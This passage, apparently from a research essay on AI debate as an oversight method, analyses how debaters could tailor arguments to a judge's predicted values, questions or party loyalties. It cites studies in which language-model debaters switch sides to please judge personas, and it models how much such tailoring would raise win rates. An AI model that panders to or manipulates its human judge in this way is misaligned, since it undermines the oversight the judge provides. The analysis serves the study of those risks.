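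The discursive dilemma arises again in long arguments. Debate was meant for questions too large for a judge to assess whole, so the debaters have to break them into parts. If two thirds of judges accept one condition and two thirds accept another, the share who accept both can be anything from one third to two thirds, and in the three-judge example it is one third. A verifier who checks only the share for each part therefore cannot work out the share for the whole, or even which side has the majority.

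One way around this is to have a single judge answer every step of a debate. The verifier draws a judge at random, the debaters argue the whole question with her as the oracle, and the process repeats with another judge. The proportion of debates that end in yes estimates the share of judges who would answer yes by their own standards. But the honest strategy in each debate is then to predict one known person's answers throughout, and a debater that can do this could also tailor its arguments to her.

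## Tailoring arguments to one judge's predicted leaning

Tailoring means choosing a position, argument or framing because a particular judge will probably favour it. Human debaters do this openly. In American high-school debate, judges describe what they like to hear in online profiles called paradigms, which competitors read before a round. Two critics of the practice, former competitor Matthew Adelstein and former coach James Fishback, describe it in *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?*, a 2023 podcast from the free-speech organisation FIRE. Adelstein says that teams at many tournaments also rank the judges from 1 to 6 in order of preference.

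According to Fishback, a judge's paradigm typically used to contain requests for a measured speaking pace, primary sources and some explanation of why an argument mattered. In some newer ones, judges state political commitments. One judge, a former college champion, wrote that she would never vote for arguments she considered capitalist or imperialist, such as a defence of capitalism. The two critics picked out their examples, so these can't show how common such judges are, but they do show how much the information in a paradigm can vary. A debater can use a request for primary sources to argue its case well, but all it can learn from a refusal to vote for capitalism is which case to avoid.

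### Side, considerations and framing

Suppose a debate about assisted dying comes before a judge who, a debater predicts, cares more about protecting vulnerable patients than about personal choice.

If the debater can choose its answer, it can oppose legalisation because this judge probably opposes it too. Many experiments prevent this by assigning sides.

A debater that has to argue for legalisation can still choose which considerations to raise. It can leave out personal choice and argue that a regulated system protects vulnerable patients better than a hidden practice with no safeguards. Everything it says may be true, and the argument may even be good, but the judge will not hear the case from personal choice unless somebody else raises it.

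Framing is the choice of words for a given consideration. Suppose the proposed law requires two doctors to confirm every request. A debater can describe this rule as a barrier against pressure from relatives or as a guarantee that doctors will take the patient's own decision seriously. Each description connects the same rule to a different value.

Tailoring weakens a verdict as evidence most when the debater can choose which side to argue. If it always takes the side its judge already favours, its wins are evidence of what judges think, but tell us almost nothing about whether the position is right. When the sides are fixed, the judge at least hears a case for each answer, although tailoring may make one case look stronger than it is.

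### Where adaptation becomes manipulation

Every competent speaker adapts to an audience, and few people object when a doctor explains the same operation differently to a surgeon and to a frightened patient. There are several criteria for when adapting becomes manipulation, and they lead to different conclusions about the assisted dying case.

On a strict view, a debater manipulates a judge only by making false or misleading statements. A debater could then argue for legalisation before one judge and against it before another without doing anything wrong, as long as each statement was accurate. Defenders of this view can concede that a one-sided selection of truths also misleads, but argue that each side in a debate is supposed to be one-sided.

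Others look at how the influence works. Evidence about safeguards gives a protection-minded judge a reason she can examine and reject. Repeating a harrowing story about a coerced patient until she stops weighing anything else exploits a weakness in her reasoning. This distinction is attractive but hard to apply to framing, because any description of the two-doctor rule will bring some value to mind, and there may be no neutral description to compare it with.

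A more practical test is whether the tactic would still work if the judge knew about it. A judge who learned that the debater had picked the safeguards argument with her in mind might still find it a good argument, but she would probably trust the system less if she learned that it was arguing the opposite side before her colleague. Experimenters could run this test by telling judges about the tailoring and seeing whether they changed their votes. The test's weakness is that a strongly biased judge may not care about the tailoring.

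We can also ask whether the speaker accepts the reasons it offers. This works fairly well for people, but a debater assigned a side has to offer reasons it may not accept, and it's unclear what an AI system believes.

For debate as a training method, the most useful standard is probably the answer a judge would give after full reflection, which is the target Irving and Askell set. Tailoring an argument to a judge is helpful if it moves her towards that answer and harmful if it moves her away. The same safeguards argument could do either, depending on what she had overlooked. The reward depends only on her vote, so it doesn't reflect which of these happened.

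### AI models that take the judge's side

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models choose a position to suit the judge. They began with 300 subjective questions: 50 moral dilemmas from cognitive science papers, 200 scenarios from a collection of moral choices, and 50 contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

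Each model answered each question five times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145. For these they wrote judge personas by hand to conflict with the model's view. If a model put duty above retribution, for instance, the persona might be a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The researchers gave the model the question, the two possible stances and the persona, told it to convince the judge, and had it choose a stance to defend. In a control condition, it made the same choice without a persona.

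All four models rarely departed from their prior view without a persona to read, but changed sides far more often when they had one. In both debate and consultancy, where the model argues without an opponent, a gap this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments if the persona made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate.

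The models probably pandered partly because the researchers had told them to persuade. A lawyer with the same instructions, free to choose which side to represent, might well do the same. But debate training also rewards persuasion, so the result is relevant to it even if the models would not pander without such instructions.

A more serious limit is that the judge never played the persona that models changed sides to please. Carro and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and told it to be analytical and objective. The experiment therefore shows that models pander, but it can't show whether pandering helps them win. The researchers list the effect of stance choice on win rates as an open question.

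The models may even have lost votes with this judge by changing sides. In the debates, every model faced every other, and in one format each pair argued both stances. Carro and colleagues scored the results with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by whom they beat. All four models had higher ratings when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. But another model, GPT-5-chat, rated individual arguments as clearer and more relevant when they went against the debater's prior view. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one doesn't believe may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI.

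The judge's own leaning could also explain why the models did better on the side they believed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same question repeatedly, with different debaters and arguments, it picked the same stance 84.5% of the time in debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, 85.9% when they took turns, and 77.7% in consultancy. If these figures measure the share of verdicts that went to the more common stance, random verdicts would have produced about 58% to 64%. The debaters also tended to rank moral rules consistently, such as putting the law above a promise. If the judge ranked the rules the same way, the believed side would have won more often even if the models argued both sides equally well.

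With a judge this consistent, a debater's choice of side matters more than its arguments. A debater that could predict her usual stance and argue for it would win about 85% of its debates, compared with 50% if it picked a side at random.

Evidence from human judges supports this, though it comes from factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from GPT-4o, either as two debaters or as a lone consultant arguing for a randomly assigned answer. Their published counts imply that the judge ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 86% of sessions when it argued for her initial answer, and in about 60% when it argued against it. A consultant that knew each judge's initial answer could therefore have raised its success rate from about 73% to 86% by always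 arguing for that answer. It would not have had to change anyone's mind, since most judges it agreed with kept their initial answer.

### What a prediction is worth

When the sides are fixed, predicting a judge's leaning helps only if different arguments work on different judges. Suppose a debater has to defend legalising assisted dying. It can build its case on personal choice or on safeguards for vulnerable patients. Half the judges in the pool are type A and put choice first, and the other half are type B and put protection first. The debater's chances of winning are:

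| | Type A judge | Type B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Case from personal choice | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Case from safeguards | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If the debater knows nothing about the judge, it wins 55% of the time with either case, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. With perfect knowledge it always picks the matching case and wins 70%. If its prediction is right with probability a, whichever type the judge is, its chance of winning is

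0.7a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.3a.

A debater who predicts the judge's leaning correctly 80% of the time therefore wins 64% of debates. This debater gains 9 of the 15 percentage points that perfect knowledge of the leaning would add.

More generally, in an evenly divided pool the gain over a blind choice is (a − 0.5) × g, where a is the probability that the debater predicts the judge's leaning correctly and g is the difference in success rate between the matching and the mismatched case, here 0.3. The debater gains nothing if it can only guess the judge's leaning or if both cases work equally well on every judge.

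Predicting a judge's leaning is less valuable when one type of judge is more common. If 80% of judges are type A, a debater that always argues from choice wins 64% of the time without knowing anything about the individual judge. Predictions have to be right more than 80% of the time to improve on that.

Predicting a judge's leaning is less useful when a debater has a good all-purpose argument. Suppose a third case, perhaps one that combines choice and safeguards, wins 60% of the time before either type of judge. Tailoring wins more often only if 0.4 + 0.3a is more than 0.6, so the prediction has to be right more than two thirds of the time. If the all-purpose case wins 65% of the time, the required accuracy rises to about 83%. A debater that tailors its case and guesses wrong wins only 40% of the time, so tailoring to a weak prediction can be worse than using the all-purpose case.

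### Predicting a judge's vote

Some trial lawyers pay consultants to predict which way potential jurors lean. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni et al., 2026) compares such consultants with simple statistical models. The researchers recruited 410 mock jurors online. Each juror completed a questionnaire about their background and attitudes, read a summary of a wrongful-termination case and gave a verdict. Three consultants saw the questionnaires and predicted whether each juror would favour the dismissed worker or the company.

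The consultants' majority prediction was right for 69.3% of the 137 jurors held back for testing. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was right for 81.8% of them after training on the answers and verdicts of 273 other jurors. Always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 57% of the time. If these accuracies carried over to the assisted dying example, a debater would win about 57% of debates using the simple guess, 61% using the consultants' predictions and 65% using the random forest's.

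These results may not carry over to AI debate. The researchers dropped jurors who sided with neither party, and these may be the people whose leanings are hardest to predict. The random forest learned from hundreds of verdicts in the same case, and a debater facing a new topic would not have that data. A debater could also know which side a juror favours without knowing which argument would move her. But an AI debater in training may see thousands of verdicts from one judge, far more than any jury consultant gets.

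A random forest that used only jurors' attitudes was exactly as accurate as one that also used demographic details such as race and gender. The most informative items included jurors' views on diversity programmes and which side they said would have a harder time convincing them. The models still did fairly well with a random half of the questionnaire, so the relevant information was spread over many answers.

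### Hiding the judge's identity

One defence is to keep debaters from learning who the judge is. In the assisted dying example, this would cut the success rate of a debater that predicts the judge's leaning with 80% accuracy from 64% to 55%. Experimenters can easily withhold this kind of information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded judges' existing beliefs about scientific topics but did not disclose them to the debaters.

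Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure in a second experiment, using GPT-4o judges with personas that matched the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. There is no sign here that disclosure did harm, but the result is weak evidence about tailoring. Both debaters saw the persona, so the one defending the truth could use it too, and a value dispute would have no agreed answer against which to score the judges.

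Removing a judge's name and demographic details may also do less than it seems to hide her leaning. If most of the predictive information is in a judge's attitudes, as it was for the mock jurors, a debater can infer her leaning from anything that expresses them. In the study with human participants, Rahman and colleagues let judges question the debaters between rounds. If a judge's first question in a debate on assisted dying is how doctors would detect pressure from relatives, she has probably shown which value she puts first.

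To see how quickly this could happen, suppose in the same example that type B judges ask about safeguards with probability 0.8 and type A judges with probability 0.2, and that otherwise they ask about personal choice. One question then lets the debater predict the judge's type with 80% accuracy, and it can argue for the rest of the debate as if the judge had not been hidden. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, one question gives only 60% accuracy. Three independent questions raise this to about 65% if the debater predicts the type that most of them point to, which would make its chance of winning about 59%.

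Banning questions would prevent the judge from revealing her leaning through them, but she would lose her chance to clear up misunderstandings or press a debater on a weak point. A compromise would be to make the debaters submit their main arguments before they see any questions. They could then adjust only their replies to suit her.

Hiding the judge's identity does little if one AI judge decides every debate, because the debater can learn any consistent leaning from the verdicts alone. It works best when judges rotate, though the debater can still learn how opinion divides across the pool.

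In competitive debate, judges publish their preferences in statements called paradigms. Both teams can then adapt, so neither gains from private knowledge. But judges don't always put everything in their paradigms. Adelstein lost the last round of his school career, nominally about water policy, after the other team attacked him over a social media post. Fishback says nothing in that judge's paradigm suggested he would accept that kind of argument.

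### Matching arguments to moral values

How useful a prediction is also depends on how much more persuasive a matching argument is. Psychologists have studied this kind of matching as moral reframing, which means defending a position in terms of the audience's values instead of one's own. Much of the work uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. American liberals tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

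Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, tested reframed arguments on four political issues. According to Stanford News (2015), conservatives found a case for same-sex marriage less persuasive when it appealed to fairness and equality than when it appealed to values they held more strongly. Results were similar for conservatives who read a case for national health insurance, and for liberals who read cases for military spending and for making English the official language. Feinberg and Willer also found that people seldom reframe arguments unprompted, and they suggest that advocates' own convictions make it harder to do so. A language model that can argue from any set of values on request may not have this difficulty.

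Later results are less consistent. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* extended the idea to elections. A loyalty argument against Donald Trump reduced conservatives' support for him more than a fairness argument did, but the difference was not significant among liberals. Against Hillary Clinton, the fairness argument worked better on liberals, and the choice of argument made no difference among conservatives.

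Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism*, compared environmental messages that appealed to loyalty, authority or purity with a plain message in a preregistered study of 705 American adults. None of the moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in their intentions to conserve or their interest in learning more. The messages were probably not too subtle, since most readers in a pilot study had correctly identified the value behind each one. However, Kim and colleagues also report that a Turkish study replicated Feinberg and Willer's earlier finding that an appeal to purity made conservatives more favourable to environmental protection.

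These studies use different comparisons, which may explain part of the conflict. Feinberg and Willer's environmental experiment compared an appeal to purity with an appeal to care, so the difference could come from the match, the mismatch or both. Kim and colleagues compared a matching message with a plain one. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) separated the two effects and found that mismatched messages can reduce persuasion. With political values, the harm from a mismatch was larger than the benefit from a match. A debater may therefore gain more from avoiding arguments that clash with a particular judge's values than from finding arguments that match them.

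Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, ran the experiment closest to the assisted dying example. They asked 375 Americans to rate nine moral positions on a scale from −100 to 100, then to rate them again a week later. Before the second rating, some participants read a short argument for each position based on care and fairness, some read one based on loyalty, authority or purity, and the rest read nothing. One position was that a person has no right to end their own life, even when they are ready to die. The purity version argued that life is sacred, and the care version described the grief of the people left behind. Average changes in agreement across all nine positions were:

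| Arguments read | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | +4.5 | −5.5 |
| Care and fairness | +5.7 | +5.6 |

Arguments from care and fairness worked about equally well on liberals and conservatives, and on conservatives they did at least as well as the alternative. Knowing a participant's politics would therefore not have helped anyone choose between these arguments. This resembles the all-purpose case in the model, where the safe choice is the same for every judge.

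But people's values predicted their responses better than the labels "liberal" and "conservative" did. Jansson and Strimling measured how strongly each participant endorsed each set of values, on a scale from 0 to 5. A political moderate might score 4 on loyalty, authority and purity and 2.5 on care and fairness. According to their fitted equations, she would move about 18 points towards a position after reading arguments that match her stronger values, and about 2 points away after reading arguments based on care and fairness. These are rough extrapolations from groups of 113 and 125 people, who filled in the values questionnaire after reading the arguments. Still, a debater would probably gain much more from knowing a judge's values than from knowing her political party.

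An early automated system had mixed success with this kind of matching. *The Moral Debater* (2022) describes software that builds arguments around chosen moral values. Participants ranked two value-based arguments and one ordinary argument on the same topic. Conservatives put one of the value-based arguments first 75% of the time and liberals 63% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from random ranking. Liberals ranked the argument based on loyalty, authority and purity last more often than first.

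Evidence from outside politics is broader. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) reviewed 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives. Jansson and Strimling read it as showing that matching can change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. But very few such experiments resemble a debate, where the judge hears the other side's full case before deciding.

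### Personalised persuasion by AI systems

Findings also differ on how much personal information helps AI persuasion. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts this with other large studies, in which targeted messages added little to what a strong general prompt achieved. The largest, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that personalisation was ineffective in that study.

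These findings are compatible. A system with personal information can beat human opponents because it argues well in general, so researchers have to compare it with an equally capable system that lacks the information to find out what the information adds. Tailoring has less to add when the general argument is already strong. In the assisted dying example, the all-purpose case likewise meant that predictions of the judge's leaning had to be more accurate for tailoring to help.

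General techniques can also move votes within a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged a debate about a detective story. The researchers added jargon, extra length, fallacies or an emphasis on the first information presented to one side's arguments. This shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only alterations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an arbitrary change of style might have less effect. But they had not adapted the alterations to individual judges, and a debater could use them on anyone.

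Another possible reason for weak results is that many studies use the wrong information to personalise messages. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to a person's age or opinions should do little if those traits matter little to that person. Tailoring to personality or moral values should work better. The mock juror study and the fitted equations from Jansson and Strimling both fit this argument, although neither tested an AI system that tailors messages. There is also little evidence, as only one of the studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

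Personalising an appeal for the wrong person has a more consistent effect than personalising it correctly. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared charity appeals that were generic, correctly personalised or personalised for somebody else. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two experiments, while appeals personalised for somebody else did worse than both alternatives in each. A debater that is unsure of its judge's leaning may therefore do best with an argument that suits almost anyone, and tailor its case only once her questions or past verdicts have made her leaning clear.

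## Biases tied to the judge's group identity

A debater that has worked out a judge's values can offer her an argument that fits them. If it also knows which party or church she belongs to, it can more easily keep the argument it already has and mention that her group supports it. If the mention changes her verdict even though the argument and the facts stay the same, she has an identity-linked bias.

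### A test that changes only the label

The definition describes an experiment. Take a debate on assisted dying in which one side defends a law requiring two doctors to confirm every request. Prepare two copies of the transcript that differ in one phrase, so that one copy attributes the proposal to the judge's own party and the other to the party she opposes. Then divide a group of similar judges at random and give each half one copy. The size of the bias is

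P(vote for the law | argument, own party's label) − P(vote for the law | argument, other party's label).

A difference of zero means the label had no effect on average, however strongly the judges feel about the law. The label can name the people who hold a view, as it does here, or the people the view supposedly benefits.

Judges may also favour one side because of their values, their factual beliefs or ordinary confirmation bias, which is the tendency to seek out and overrate information that supports what one already believes. Each of these responds to a different change in the debate:

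| What drives the verdict | A change that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Identity-linked bias | Attribute the same argument to another group |
| A value the judge holds | Keep the label and appeal to a different value |
| A prior factual belief | Keep the label and supply strong evidence on the disputed fact |
| Confirmation bias | Reverse a study's result, keep its method, and see whether she now finds the method weaker |

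A judge can show confirmation bias without identifying with any group. One who expects safeguards to fail may criticize a study that found them effective and accept an equally good study that found them ineffective, without knowing or caring who ran either.

The label test compares similar judges who read different labels. Comparing the verdicts of conservatives and liberals cannot replace it, because the two groups differ in their values and factual beliefs as well as their loyalties, and any of these differences could explain a gap between their verdicts.

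### Hard cases for the definition

A religious judge might vote against assisted dying because she thinks human life is sacred. Her faith probably taught her this, but that doesn't make her verdict an identity-linked bias. She is responding to the value if she finds the argument from sanctity just as strong when an atheist philosopher makes it. If she finds the same words less convincing when they come from a rival church, she is responding partly to the speaker's group.

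Bias is harder to identify when a judge believes her church has moral authority. She treats the church's teaching as a reason to believe a claim, and she loses that reason when the claim is no longer labeled as the church's. The test would still count her change of verdict as identity-linked bias, but whether she is making a mistake depends on whether the church deserves her trust.

A judge may also trust her party because of its record. Suppose the proposed law leaves the details of its safeguards to ministers, and her party has a better history of writing careful regulations. The party's name is then evidence of what the law will do. Her best estimate of the facts therefore differs between the two copies of the transcript even though the argument is the same, so the test has failed to hold the facts fixed.

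The remedy is to state in the transcript whatever a reasonable judge might infer from the label. Suppose that when the law's safeguards are vague, 70% of judges back it under their own party's label and 40% under the other party's. When the transcript sets out the safeguards in full, the figures are 60% and 52%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 8, which suggests that most of it came from inferences about the safeguards. The remaining 8 points are a better estimate of the bias, though some judges may still reasonably doubt that the other party would enforce the safeguards it wrote.

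The labels for the people who benefit must also be chosen carefully. A judge who supports a benefit for disabled people and opposes the same benefit for bankers is probably responding to the difference in need. A fair test would compare groups with equal needs, such as poor families in a city that votes for her party and equally poor families in a rural area that votes against it.

### How strongly party labels move opinions

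The best-known experiment of this kind is in Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003). Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a description of either a generous or a strict welfare programme. When the description didn't mention a party, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When it said which party supported the programme, the students mostly followed their own party, even if that meant liberals backing the strict programme or conservatives backing the generous one. They denied that the party's position had influenced them, but thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents.

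Cohen's last study suggests how this happens. The party label changed what participants assumed the policy would do and which moral values they associated with it. This makes the result harder to classify, because some participants may have reasoned sensibly that a programme their party supported must have merits the description left out, while others may have started from loyalty and found a moral justification afterwards. Asking participants would not have shown which they had done, since they didn't recognise the label's influence.

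Later experiments found that party labels matter but seldom overwhelm everything else. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, the political scientist John Bullock (2011) gave people more substantial information about a policy along with the positions of party politicians. The information affected their attitudes at least as much as the party positions. Most people know little about most policies, and a label may affect them most when they have little else to go on, whereas a debate gives the judge much more information.

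Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) came closer to the conditions of a debate in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They showed 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and sometimes also told them that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did. But the arguments persuaded people about as much when they were told the leader's position as when they weren't.

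If judges respond in the same way, a debater that invokes the judge's party gains support without making the judge ignore the other side's arguments. Suppose a good argument adds 6 points to a side's support and a party label adds 9. A debater that used only the label would then beat one that used only the argument, even though the judge had considered both. However, these participants read short messages, and no opponent told them that the leader's view was irrelevant.

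### Identity-protective cognition

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and several colleagues proposed a broader explanation, identity-protective cognition, in which people assess evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with a group they depend on. One person's mistaken belief about gun control has almost no effect on policy, but openly disagreeing with friends, family or a congregation can have serious consequences for that person. People may do this without planning to, by looking harder for flaws in evidence that would put them at odds with their group.

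In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked 202 Americans to act as jurors and watch the same video of a demonstration that police had broken up. Half believed the protesters were outside a clinic to oppose abortion, and the rest believed they were outside a recruitment centre to oppose the military's ban on openly gay service members. Jurors who had similar cultural outlooks but believed they were watching different protests disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked or threatened pedestrians.

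This comes close to the label test, since the visible conduct was the same and only the description changed. But the description named a cause as well as a type of person, so a juror who thinks abortion is wrong might side with the protesters out of that conviction rather than loyalty to opponents of abortion as a group. The result shows that a political description can change what people report seeing, but not that group identity is the reason.

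In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers that is easy to misread, because the right conclusion requires comparing ratios, not just the largest figures. In one version the table showed whether a skin cream worked, and in another whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. By swapping the column headings, the researchers made the same numbers support opposite conclusions. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream, as expected. On the handgun ban, they did much better when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap between political groups was widest among the most numerate.

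If this held generally, choosing more capable judges for AI debates could make political bias worse. Later work gives little support to the idea that skill increases the bias. In an experiment on refugees and crime with 1,015 Swedish adults, Lind and colleagues (2022) also found that people read a table more accurately when it suited their outlook, but more numerate participants showed less of this tendency (*Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*). Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link in either direction, as they report in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. The evidence is therefore stronger for the bias itself than for the idea that skill makes it worse.

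The bias in the handgun experiment may not come from group identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that experiments of this kind don't separate the effect of political loyalty from that of prior belief. Someone who already has good evidence that handgun bans reduce crime should be more suspicious of a table that shows the opposite. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary the group label while leaving the prior belief alone. The handgun experiment varied the table's conclusion instead, so it can't show which explanation is right.

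There is also some evidence that training reduces this bias. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested 253 sitting judges in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* and found them as politically divided as the public on topics such as climate change. But when both groups interpreted statutes in invented cases, political outlook biased the public's decisions and not the judges'. Legal training gives judges shared rules for reading a statute. A person judging a debate about assisted dying has no comparable rules, so the benefit may not carry over.

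### Debates before judges with opposed factual beliefs

Experiments on AI debate have mostly studied judges' prior factual beliefs. The most direct example is a COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. One of the claims they judged was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not look up either.

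People judged correctly in 70.1% of the debates. Across COVID-19 and climate claims, debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10%. Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, while consultancy, which uses a single persuasive adviser, left them more confident than their accuracy justified. The Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes and is better when lower, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 over a debate but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 over a consultancy.

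The two conditions did not have identical judges, though. The debates came second, and Rahman and colleagues invited back 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Some of debate's advantage could therefore reflect practice or selection. The similar Brier scores at the start suggest the returning judges didn't know more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

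Both belief groups did better with debate than with consultancy. The gain on COVID-19 claims was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. It is tempting to conclude that debate works best for people whose beliefs are already sound, but the statistical analysis doesn't establish this:

| | Odds of a correct verdict, mainstream judges relative to sceptics | 95% confidence interval |
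|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.70 | 0.42 to 1.10 |
| Debate | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.71 |

Both intervals include 1, the value that indicates no difference between the groups. The estimated odds ratio for how much debate changed the gap between them is 1.55, and its interval also includes 1 (0.87 to 2.74). The data are consistent with debate helping mainstream judges more, but also with it helping both groups equally.

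AI judges with personas judged up to 78.5% of debates correctly, outperforming the human participants. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as people. But personas did not make the AI judges agree more often with the humans they described when judging debates. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. For sceptical participants, agreement fell from 70.4% to 64.8%. In consultancy, personas increased agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

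Higher accuracy helps when an AI judge is used to check facts, but a judge that avoids a sceptic's mistakes is a poor guide to how the sceptic would respond to a debate. This also limits what we can learn about a divided public from a panel of contrasting personas. In a value dispute, a difference between the persona's judgment and the person's could not be called higher accuracy, and it would be unclear whether the persona had improved on the person's judgment or misrepresented it.

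Rahman and colleagues sorted judges by their beliefs and did not vary a group label, so the experiment doesn't measure identity-linked bias. Group loyalty also had little chance to affect the verdicts, given how the debaters argued. Their most common tactic was pointing to conflicting evidence, which they did in 67% of debates before both groups of judges, and they rarely tried to build rapport or tell stories. These debaters were told to persuade but weren't trained on the judges' verdicts. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts might learn to mention the judge's party if doing so won votes.

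### Confirmation bias without a group

People can also favour an answer because they learned early that a usually reliable source supports it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 192 people, who each answered four hard two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, then answered again. They knew the model was usually right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that it got exactly three of the four right when asked directly.

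Half the participants first read a short AI-written argument for each answer, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side. They moved less towards the model's answer. The odds they gave it roughly tripled on average, compared with a fivefold increase among the other participants. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although this comparison was exploratory. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. Their final confidence ratings were less well calibrated. Always accepting the model's answer would have given 75% accuracy.

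Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) centred a conference version, also titled *Confirmation Bias*, on a later, longer experiment. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, gave a revised probability, and then researched online for about 20 minutes before deciding. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as 73% of final answers were correct with it and 74% without it. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

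More worryingly, doing research increased people's confidence in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Several participants explained that they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

That reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and research turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise her confidence from 75% to about 80%, and someone who finds one should lower it to about 33%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66%, because the drops, though less frequent, are much larger than the rises. The same holds for any other figures, as long as she knows how often research exposes an error. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they must have overestimated how often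 20 minutes of searching would expose a mistake, misread what they found, or both.

Recchia and colleagues stress that these methods were simple and that they did not test debates with several rounds. They also point out that in most comparisons the consultant is wrong about half the time by design, as it was in Rahman's COVID-19 study. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better using an oversight method than with a leading AI model that argued for its own best answer.

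Neither experiment compared the same answer under different labels, so neither shows how much of the deference came from knowing that the answer was the model's. But they suggest a risk for debates about values. A judge who hears early on that her party or church supports one answer may treat everything that follows as confirmation, and she is even less likely to come across a fact that proves her wrong.

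### The same verdict from loyalty and from conviction

Rahman and colleagues could check every verdict on the COVID-19 claims against a known answer. If a group label had led judges astray, more of their verdicts would have been wrong. The researchers could have detected those extra errors, though the answers alone would not have identified the cause. Assisted dying has no agreed answer, so a vote cast out of group loyalty doesn't look like a mistake.

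Suppose two debaters each argue against legalisation before similar judges. One tells them that the law is a project of the party they dislike. The other says that frail patients will feel pressure to die. Each wins 65% of its debates. The researchers then rerun both debates with the party's name removed, and again with the judges' own party named as the law's sponsor:

| Share of votes against legalisation | Other party sponsors the law | No party named | Judges' own party sponsors the law |
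|---|---|---|---|
| Debater that appeals to loyalty | 65% | 51% | 38% |
| Debater that appeals to protecting patients | 65% | 64% | 63% |

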